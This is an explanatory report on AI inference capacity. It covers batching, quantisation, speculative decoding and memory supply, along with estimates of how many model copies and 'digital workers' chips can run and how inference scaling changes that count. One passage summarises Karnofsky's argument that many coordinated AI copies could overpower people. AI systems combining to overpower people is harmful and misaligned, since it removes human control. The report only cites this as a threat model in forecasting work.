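Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic per token but larger batches to use a chip fully. Each mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, of which each token uses 8, along with one more expert that every token uses. When only one copy is running, the chips read a small part of the model. Different copies use different experts, and if the choices are random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 100 copies uses 96 per cent of the 256. The chips then read almost the whole model but do arithmetic with only 37 billion parameters per copy, which raises the balance point from about 300 copies to more than 5,000.

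Operators get batches of that size by spreading the experts over many chips and sending each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that generated 22,300 tokens a second per eight-chip server. The traffic between chips limits how fast each copy can run. Zhao and colleagues calculate theoretical ceilings of 67 tokens a second with the network between ordinary servers and about 1,200 with Nvidia's much faster links among 72 chips.

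At lower precision, each parameter takes up fewer bytes, so the model needs less memory and the chip reads it faster. Erdil compares three versions of Llama 3 70B, each with the number of chips and batch size that best balance speed against cost for customers who will pay for speed. With two-byte parameters, the model runs on 13 chips at 83 tokens a second per copy and costs $0.70 per million tokens. With one byte, it needs 7 chips, runs at 99 tokens a second and costs $0.37. With half a byte, it needs 4 chips, runs at 122 tokens a second and costs $0.23. Storing the KV cache at lower precision also frees memory for more copies, but Singh reports that simple methods increasingly damage output quality as precision falls below half a byte per number.

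Speculative decoding makes each copy faster by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. The software keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first rejected one, then replaces the rejected token. The rule for rejecting tokens ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a pass produces about three tokens on average.

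In Erdil's calculations, this technique raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by only 12 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that drafts one token ahead, and Zhao and colleagues report that it makes the model write 1.8 times as fast. The technique does little to increase the number of copies. It slightly reduces total output in DeepSeek's case, and the gain shrinks as batches approach the balance point, where the chip has no idle arithmetic capacity left.

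Many operators also run prefill and decode on separate chips. If one chip did both, a long prompt could delay the next token of every copy on it. Using separate chips also lets the operator choose hardware for each phase. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) argues that the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, suits decode well because decode needs memory more than arithmetic. The H20 does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second but reads 4 terabytes from memory a second, so it reaches its balance point at 37 copies. Some models now handle the two phases differently too. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses 8 billion active parameters per token to read and 16 billion to write, which suits agents that read far more than they write.

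### The supply of memory bandwidth

Memory often limits decode, so the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips gives a rough measure of how much text they can produce. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped since 2022 can read a total of 70 million terabytes a second (90 per cent range 68 to 75 million), as much as about 21 million H100s, and that this total grows 4.1-fold each year (range 4.0 to 4.5). The estimate leaves out smaller manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras, and it includes chips not yet installed. Bandwidth is also a less useful measure for models with very small caches, which are more likely to be limited by arithmetic.

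Most of this growth allows more copies to run but does little to speed up each one. SemiAnalysis reports that the bandwidth of a single chip rises two- to threefold with each generation, while the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. By the cube-root rule, that makes a copy of the same model 26 to 44 per cent faster per generation. Adding more chips of the same kind doesn't speed up a copy that already runs on the best number of them, but the extra chips can always run another replica.

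Memory is also the largest part of the cost of making an AI chip. In Epoch AI's estimates, its share of component costs for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. The late 2025 share could be anywhere from 54 to 73 per cent if the costs of all components were at the extremes of their likely ranges. The processors' share stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. Spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. AI chips used over 90 per cent of the HBM made in 2025, so manufacturers can get little more by diverting it from other products and have to build new capacity.

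## How many copies of a frontier model can be run?

The chips that train a frontier model can then run roughly a hundred thousand to a million copies of it, each writing about as fast as a person thinks. A large AI company has many times more chips than one training run uses, so its whole fleet could run tens of millions of copies. The number of human workers those copies equal is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how much text a model has to write to do an hour of a person's work.

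### The training cluster

Suppose a developer finishes a training run in *T* seconds and then uses the same chips for inference. The run took as much arithmetic as generating 3*D* tokens, so chips that worked equally efficiently in inference could write 3*D*/*T* tokens a second. In practice they reach a fraction *v* of their peak speed in inference and a different fraction, *u*, in training. If each copy writes *s* tokens a second, then

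copies = 3*D* / (*T* × *s*) × *v*/*u*

The model in the earlier example was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so 3*D* is 36 trillion. If the run took 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could generate 4.6 million tokens a second, assuming its chips are as efficient in inference as in training. That is enough for about 460,000 copies running at 10 tokens a second each. If inference is only a quarter as efficient as training, the number falls to about 115,000.

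For copies with short contexts, assuming a quarter of training's chip utilization is cautious. DeepSeek's servers, which each wrote 14,800 tokens a second with 37 billion active parameters, used about 14 per cent of their chips' 16-bit arithmetic capacity, more than half of the 25 per cent assumed for training. But their contexts averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and agents with much longer ones would lower the figure on most models.

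The formula does not include the number of parameters. A model twice as large takes twice as much arithmetic per token, both to train and to run. To train it on the same text in the same 90 days, the developer needs a cluster twice as fast, and that cluster can run as many copies of the large model as the original cluster could run of the small one.

Training on more text raises the number of copies, because it adds to the arithmetic needed for training but not to the arithmetic needed to run the model for one token. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same chips, running the model as efficiently as they trained it, could generate 12.7 million tokens a second, enough for 1.3 million copies. At a quarter of that efficiency, they could run about 320,000. In the Chinchilla proportions, a hundredfold increase in training computation goes with ten times as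 much text, so it multiplies the number of copies by ten. Reinforcement learning also raises the number. If it takes as much arithmetic as pre-training and all of training still takes 90 days, the developer needs twice as many chips and can then run twice as many copies.

The formula also depends on how long the developer trains the model and how fast the developer chooses to run each copy, neither of which has anything to do with the model's ability. A developer could train the example model over 180 days on half as many chips, and would then be able to run half as many copies. The cluster that runs 460,000 copies at 10 tokens a second could run 77,000 at 60 tokens a second, or somewhat fewer, since fast copies use chips less efficiently. Total tokens per second is therefore a more stable measure than the number of copies.

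### Estimates from 2022 to 2025

People were making this calculation before any model could do much useful research. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for a year. His point was that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them, if enough of the systems worked together. His estimate is so high because he relied on forecasts that human-level AI would take far more computation to train than any model of the time.

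Lukas Finnveden instead based his estimate on language models in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). He supposed that a developer used a large part of the world's chips to train a model with the Chinchilla study's ratio of parameters to training data. The same computing budget could then produce at least 20 million tokens a second, enough to run 2 million copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected developers to be running huge numbers of weaker models well before they had one that could match a good researcher.

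Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to GPT-4. He assumed that it had 500 billion parameters and was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies 10 trillion training tokens. He calculated that 300,000 copies could run at 10 tokens a second, which matches the formula above. He expected GPT-5 to have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which would raise the count to 3 million, and GPT-6 to raise it tenfold again. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

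In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the first AI systems to match people generally could be run as perhaps 100 million human equivalents. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost per token roughly flat as models improved, while the number of chips kept growing. He also counted a person's thinking as about 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate, so the same number of tokens equals six times as many workers in his estimate.

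In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even a million copies, each generating 100 tokens a second, would produce 100 million tokens a second in total. By the formula, a cluster can reach that rate if it could train the model on 260 trillion tokens in 90 days, about eight times as many as DeepSeek used. That is a lot for pre-training alone, though reinforcement learning would account for some of those tokens.

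The most detailed of these forecasts is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Dean projects that the leading company will by then have 15 to 20 million H100 equivalents and will use 6 per cent of its computation to run automated researchers. He keeps the share low because the company would otherwise have plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments. His summary gives about 1 million copies, each working at 500 words a second, which he takes to be 50 times human thinking speed. His quarterly table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second for the same period, which is less than half as much total output.

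Dean works out the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed for 1,000 specialised inference chips that he expects in 2027. Each chip would be as fast as 100 H100s and have 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model of 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve of 1.8 terabytes, each chip has 11 terabytes left for KV caches, which he calculates is enough for 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens. Together, the chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Alternatively, each group of ten chips could share one set of the model's weights and run only ten copies. That would give 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, with about a fifteenth of the total output.

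These calculations allow about 1.25 megabytes of cache per token, over a thousand times what DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs, so memory may be less of a limit than Dean supposes. Other assumptions could make the forecast too optimistic. The chip does not exist, and Dean assumes that automated researchers will find better algorithms that shrink the company's best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027. Without that reduction, the company would probably run fewer copies or slower ones. Dean calls the division of the company's computation a best guess and says his deployment figures depend on the scenario's rapid progress.

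### How many chips the companies have

Companies seldom publish how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from reported spending, deals with cloud providers and electricity. The late-2024 and 2027 figures in the table are Dean's. Both OpenAI figures for 2025 are from Epoch AI, which based the first on reporting by The Information and later calculated the second from the data-centre power that OpenAI disclosed. The world total comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

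| Who | When | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | end of 2024 | 460,000 |
| Anthropic | end of 2024 | 360,000 |
| xAI | end of 2024 | 200,000 |
| OpenAI | autumn 2025 | 1.1 million (800,000 to 1.4 million) |
| OpenAI, from its disclosed power | 2025 | about 1.7 million |
| World | January 2026 | over 15 million |
| Leading company (forecast) | end of 2027 | 15 to 20 million |

At 25 per cent of peak speed, the 90-day training run in the example needs only about 10,500 H100s. A fleet of 1.7 million is 160 times as large, and could run about 19 million copies at the cautious efficiency if it did nothing else. But Epoch AI estimates that inference used only 44 per cent of OpenAI's chips in autumn 2025.

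OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three companies at the top of the table, together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computation in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. For Dean's forecast for the leading company to come true, therefore, both the world total and that company's share of it must grow. The total is on course so far. Dean expected 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and growth of 2.25-fold a year, while Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would rise from 15 million in January 2026 to more than Dean's figure of 100 million before the end of 2027.

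### From tokens to workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate, now often cited, divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number that would match one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token volume in two ways. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, which could do around 10^25 operations a day at 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was probably handling about 4 billion messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter more for software that calls the model directly gives 20 trillion tokens a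 day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion. This is plausible for a company of OpenAI's size, since Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month for its models in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens in a working day from the speed of human thought, which it takes to be about 380 words a minute. That is roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, if a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought.

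The alternative is to count the tokens GPT-5 uses to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives models software tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily token output corresponds to 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's median of 7 million is near the middle of that range on a log scale. The thinking-speed figure seems to affect mostly the upper end of the interval.

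The METR conversion deserves more weight because it measures how much output a model needs to finish a job. It also shows how much the choice of human rate matters. The next table applies different human rates to the same example cluster, which writes 1.16 million tokens a second at a quarter of training's efficiency.

| What one person counts as | Tokens per second | Human equivalents on the cluster |
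|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 1.2 | 1 million |
| Aschenbrenner's rate for thinking | 1.7 | 690,000 |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 220,000 |
| Epoch AI's rate for thinking | 8.4 | 140,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, low use | 28 | 42,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, high use | 280 | 4,200 |

The largest number is about 240 times the smallest, for the same chips running the same model. These figures also assume that the chips and the people work the same hours. Chips can run 24 hours a day, so Epoch AI divides a full day of tokens by an eight-hour day of human work.

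Usage totals include the tokens a model reads, so they count an agent's saved history again at every step. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85 per cent of the agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, came from saved prompts. Dividing the full agent total by a person's daily tokens would give at least six times too many workers. Published totals such as Google's may include a lot of this rereading, and they become less reliable as a measure of work as agents' share of traffic grows.

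Estimates based on the human brain are much lower. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are about 1.2 × 10^20 a second, which is enough for roughly 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large.

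The gap arises because GPT-5 does far less arithmetic than the brain is estimated to do. If GPT-5 needs 28 to 280 tokens a second to keep pace with a programmer, and each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, it does between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 6 to 360 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. For tasks GPT-5 can already do, its measured token use is the better guide, because we can check directly that it did the task. The brain figure may be more useful for a model that could do everything a person can. If such a model needs much more arithmetic per hour of work than GPT-5 does, the same chips will run far fewer copies of it.

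Estimates of the number of AI workers are hard to interpret without knowing how each defines a worker. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) estimates that all the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. But it also says their output of code and documents could equal that of 68 to 680 million people, because they write much faster. For clicking through ordinary desktop software, it finds little or no speed advantage. Agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same task.

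### Chips shipped through 2027

A newer estimate, from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye used projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, that memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents one such chip can run at the same time. An agent here means one continuously running session of a leading model, like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code. Epoch AI gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents.

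Agents can run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye equate the agents to between 140 and 700 million employees by hours worked. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. This comparison of hours does not account for the agents' speed or the quality of their work.

The choice of model affects this count more than any uncertainty about memory does. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least eleven times as many as with the leading models. So the number of agents available for a task depends heavily on whether a model that needs fewer chips per agent can do it.

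Until recently, engineers had no standard way to measure how many agents a chip can run. NVIDIA describes AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the firm Artificial Analysis that replays recorded coding sessions on a system and adds agents as long as all of them receive tokens fast enough. The recordings include pauses for tool use, typically about a second long, and requests average about 27,000 tokens. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 systems running DeepSeek-V4-Pro support up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. This is the manufacturer's own figure and applies to one speed target.

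The number of agents the world can run is growing faster than the raw speed of its chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A count of H100 equivalents therefore understates the growth in copies. The 4.6-fold figure assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Memory and the links between chips therefore matter a great deal, and one GB300 equals eight H200s on this measure.

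This pace will probably slow. The GB300's successor is only about 2.2 times as good by the same measure, and manufacturers added 3.3 times as much capacity in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of total capacity. These capacities are also calculated, and when Epoch AI checked its calculations against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

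Not all of the memory that manufacturers ship by the end of 2027 will be running agents by then. Li and Bye note that data-centre construction could delay its use, and many of the chips will be training models or running experiments. One company's automated researchers would be a small part of the total. If a company had a tenth of the chips and used 6 per cent of them for automated research, as in Dean's forecast, it could run about 200,000 to 1 million agents. That is far fewer than hundreds of millions, but far more than the roughly 10,000 people who, Epoch AI estimates, work at all the frontier laboratories combined.

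Customers may also not buy enough work to keep all the chips busy. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the chips served customers at today's prices, AI companies would take in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. If their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either companies are building for much faster growth, or prices will fall, or some chips will sit idle. Idle chips would make it easier for a laboratory to assign more copies to its own research.

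### What a copy can do

All these figures measure capacity, and a copy can replace a person only on tasks it can do. Epoch AI states that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because current models fail at many tasks however much computation they use. The METR conversion applies only to tasks GPT-5 can do, because it is based on the number of tokens the model needs to complete them.

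The count depends heavily on the task. A professional translator translates perhaps 2,500 words a day, which GPT-5 could read and rewrite in about 7,000 tokens. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day equal the work of 2.7 billion translators, far more than are needed for all the text there is to translate. The same chips could do the work of a few million programmers, but they could not do the manual work in a laboratory experiment.

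Research is a mixture of such tasks. If people still have to judge which experiments are worth running, the number of people available may limit the work long before the number of copies does. Epoch AI expects its method to become more meaningful as models take on a wider range of tasks. The method could eventually understate the models' effect, since some models may do work that no person could do.

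## What happens to the number of copies when each one thinks for longer?

If each task takes 100 times as many tokens, the same chips complete about a hundredth as many tasks. Developers accept this because inference scaling, which means using more computation when a model works on a task, often gives better results. How much this reduces the supply of automated researchers depends on how long the extra thinking stays expensive.

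### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to make a model think for longer is to let it write out more reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on problems from a mathematics competition. The newer model would have done only slightly better with the same number of tokens. Most of its improvement came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

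Ord finds that, across several models and tests, using 100 times as much computation for inference commonly raises a score from 20 to 80 per cent. The score rises with the logarithm of the computation, so each tenfold increase adds about 30 points, but the second takes ten times as much extra computation as the first.

A model can also attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of including a correct one, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. But this only helps if there is a way to recognise the correct one. Villalobos and Atkinson examined results from AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for coding competitions. Its score kept rising with more attempts when a computer could test every program, but levelled off when the system had to choose ten to submit. On an easier mathematics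 test, another model's score levelled off even when every answer could be checked, so its attempts were probably not independent.

Agents use more tokens for a different reason. The model receives the whole history of the work again at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens of file contents, test results and reasoning. After 50 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens in total. After 100 steps it has received 10.1 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

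Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured agents' token use by running eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Most of the agents' tokens were input. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching the history lowers its price but not the number of tokens in each request. SemiAnalysis reports that long agent sessions fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move caches to slower memory or disks and back.

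Using more tokens often doesn't improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs at each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that no model solved, apparently because they could not tell when to stop. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and about 2 million for the Chinese model Kimi K2.

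Token use also matched human effort poorly. Of the tasks that professionals expected to finish in under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent took more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. Any estimate of tokens per hour of human work, such as the range behind Epoch AI's figure of 7 million digital workers, is therefore an average that can be far too high or too low for a particular job.

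### Fewer tasks from the same chips

The training cluster in the earlier example generates 1.16 million tokens a second, or 100 billion a day. That is enough for 100,000 pieces of research a day if each takes a million tokens, but only 1,000 if each takes 100 million.

The number of copies running at any moment doesn't have to fall. At 10 tokens a second, the cluster runs about 115,000 copies in both cases, but each takes 116 days to finish a piece of work instead of 28 hours. If the work consists of separate attempts, the laboratory could divide each piece among 100 copies and still finish in 28 hours, with about 1,150 groups working at once. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that the number of human workdays the chips can match each day falls by the same amount whether the change is described as fewer workers or slower ones.

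The loss can exceed a hundredfold if the reasoning stays in the context. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 8B, an H100's total output fell from 1,270 tokens a second to 150 when contexts grew from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. A task that needs eight times as many tokens and a context eight times as long therefore takes about 68 times as much chip time. Models with much smaller caches avoid most of this extra loss.

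### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can often reach the same result by training a better model or by running a weaker one for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much extra inference it takes to make up for less training.

| Kind of task | Extra inference per answer | Reduction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10-fold |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100-fold |
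| Programs and formal proofs that a computer can check cheaply | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

The last row is the least certain, because it extends a curve over twice the range of the data behind it. The estimates date from 2023, when there was too little data to measure the effect of longer written reasoning. They also exclude tasks that depend on specific facts, since a model that never learned a fact usually can't work it out by thinking for longer.

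Training and thinking time can replace each other only over a limited range. In experiments with the board game Hex, programs could make up for a weaker network by searching through more possible moves. At low levels of play, about 40 times as much search replaced a tenfold increase in training. Close to perfect play, no amount of training could replace the search. Developers can combine techniques, but Villalobos and Atkinson expect the total saving to stay within a factor of 100 to 1,000 on tasks where checking answers takes a lot of resources.

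Whether a laboratory scales up training or inference makes a large difference to the number of copies it can run. Ord treats 1,000 times as much inference as worth about 100 times as much training. Under Chinchilla scaling, a hundredfold increase in training makes each token ten times as expensive to generate. A laboratory that scales up training therefore pays ten times as much to run each task, while one that scales up inference pays 1,000 times as much. The first laboratory also needs about 100 times as many chips to finish training in the same period, and it can then use those chips to run the model.

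Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to limit the inference compute used by their public models, because millions of people would use them. The companies could still run more capable, more expensive versions for a few purposes, including their own AI research. Outsiders could therefore underestimate a company's automated researchers if they judged them by its cheapest public product.

### When doubling the chips more than doubles output

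The argument that doubling a developer's chips can more than double its models' output also relies on this trade-off. Epoch AI illustrates the argument with four models. It sets *c* to 1 in the formula given earlier, so doubling training compute raises output as much as doubling inference compute.

| Model | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Output relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
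| B | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 |

The developer runs twice as much inference with model D as with model A, and each unit of inference achieves twice as much because model D is better trained.

The fourfold figure depends on *c*, but the general conclusion holds for any value above zero. In the Chinchilla results, 16 times more training cut inference to a fifth, which corresponds to a *c* of about 0.6. At that value, doubling the computation would triple output. The rates for step-by-step reasoning in the earlier table correspond to values from 1 to 1.5, at which doubling the computation would multiply output by between four and nearly six.

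The assumption that output rises in proportion to the number of copies matters more. If copies duplicate one another's research, useful results might grow only with the square root of the work done. Quadrupling the work would then double the results, and the advantage would disappear. Epoch AI also assumes stable prices. A company that wrote four times as much software would probably have to sell it for less, so its revenue would not quadruple.

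Training and inference computation can be exchanged for each other only within a limited range. This matters less when a developer doubles both, because the ratio between them stays the same and the developer never has to push the exchange to an extreme. But the increasing returns cannot continue forever. If output always grew with the square of the computation, the computation per token would keep falling until a token took less than one operation to generate. Epoch AI concludes that increasing returns last for some number of doublings, until further training stops making the model noticeably better at the task.

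A more speculative extension by Epoch AI imagines an economy in which AI systems make chips and all the new chips go into training or running AI. Each time the stock of chips doubles, so does the computation used for training. This makes AI systems more productive and raises the growth rate of the stock by a factor of 2^*c*, so growth accelerates instead of continuing at a steady percentage. The model assumes that chips never wear out and that output rises in line with the number of AI workers, so it illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

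### How long the extra cost lasts

Ord doubts that training will keep improving models with so little extra computation. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and he argues that its main benefit has been to let models make good use of more tokens. He estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1 per cent more training computation than the models they were built on, but needed about 30 times as much inference to achieve most of their headline results.

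His evidence for weak returns to reinforcement learning begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The first shows that 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent. The second shows that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The published training curve for OpenAI's later model o3 fits this pattern, rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

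Developers could afford such increases because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training. By mid-2025, xAI appeared to be using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in its model Grok 4. When the two are equal, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains from reasoning models will have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use.

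Denain, replying for Epoch AI, agrees that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible largely by letting models work for longer, and that the first users pay heavily for this, but he disputes that the cost stays high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the dollar cost fell about threefold in eight months. He estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds for benchmark prices.

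Denain also finds the evidence on reinforcement learning weak, because the comparison relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers. Ord reproduces a version with the relative scale marked, so the shortage of points is a bigger problem than the missing numbers. Denain's better argument is that methods improve. In one study of smaller training runs, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an established one.

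Ord is mostly describing the newest model on the day of its release, while Denain is describing a fixed level of ability in the years after a model first reaches it. If the first model able to do a researcher's job needed 100 times too much inference for wide use, a 5- to 10-fold annual fall would close that gap in two to three years. That would be a serious delay for a laboratory hoping to run a million automated researchers at once, but not a permanent barrier. Denain warns that the fall could slow, because very small models may never make good agents and tests may overstate the ability of models that imitate larger ones.

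Training a model to imitate its own longer reasoning could turn the recurring cost back into a one-time cost. DeepMind did this with its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. The program's network guided a search through thousands of positions, then was trained to predict the moves the search had chosen, and this process was repeated for 40 days. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the final program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players score in the low 3,000s. The network had learned enough from the search to play at a professional level without it, but search still added over 2,000 points. Ord considers a similar process plausible for language models, but as of October 2025 he had not yet seen a laboratory make it work.

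### What a fixed budget buys

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) shows how results on unsolved mathematics problems change with spending. It tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning. Extra inference should help most in cases like this, where checking an answer takes little effort.

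A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. They tracked Astra's spending at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, and its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. They excluded a third solution because it cost $405. Total spending was about $37,000 for three solutions, or about $12,000 each.

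Further attempts used larger budgets and varied set-ups. Astra solved five of the problems at least once, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

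Repeated attempts helped with the last three problems, but they weren't needed for the first two and didn't help with most of the rest. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none of them. If each attempt had a 3 per cent chance of success, as the benchmark score implies, about five should have succeeded. A laboratory with many copies might do better by spreading them over more problems. For $220,000, it could make one $300 attempt at each of the 652 open problems on Bloom's website and have money left over.

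The Lean requirement raises the cost, so a model may find an argument and then run out of money while formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

The results also became outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions appearing in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The September runs are still useful because their budgets are known, but they do not show the limit of what AI can do with these problems.

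### Consequences for governance

In a report published by the research organisation GovAI, Ord considers what would happen if developers improved models mainly by using more inference after release. Each new model would start with fewer or slower copies, which would reduce its immediate effect. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people. Policymakers could see demonstrations of such systems, and safety researchers could study them, before companies had a financial reason to deploy them widely. Their developers would also have less profit to spend on chips for more copies. By Denain's figures, the period in which the systems cost more than people might be short, since one that cost ten times a person's wage would match that wage in 12 to 17 months.

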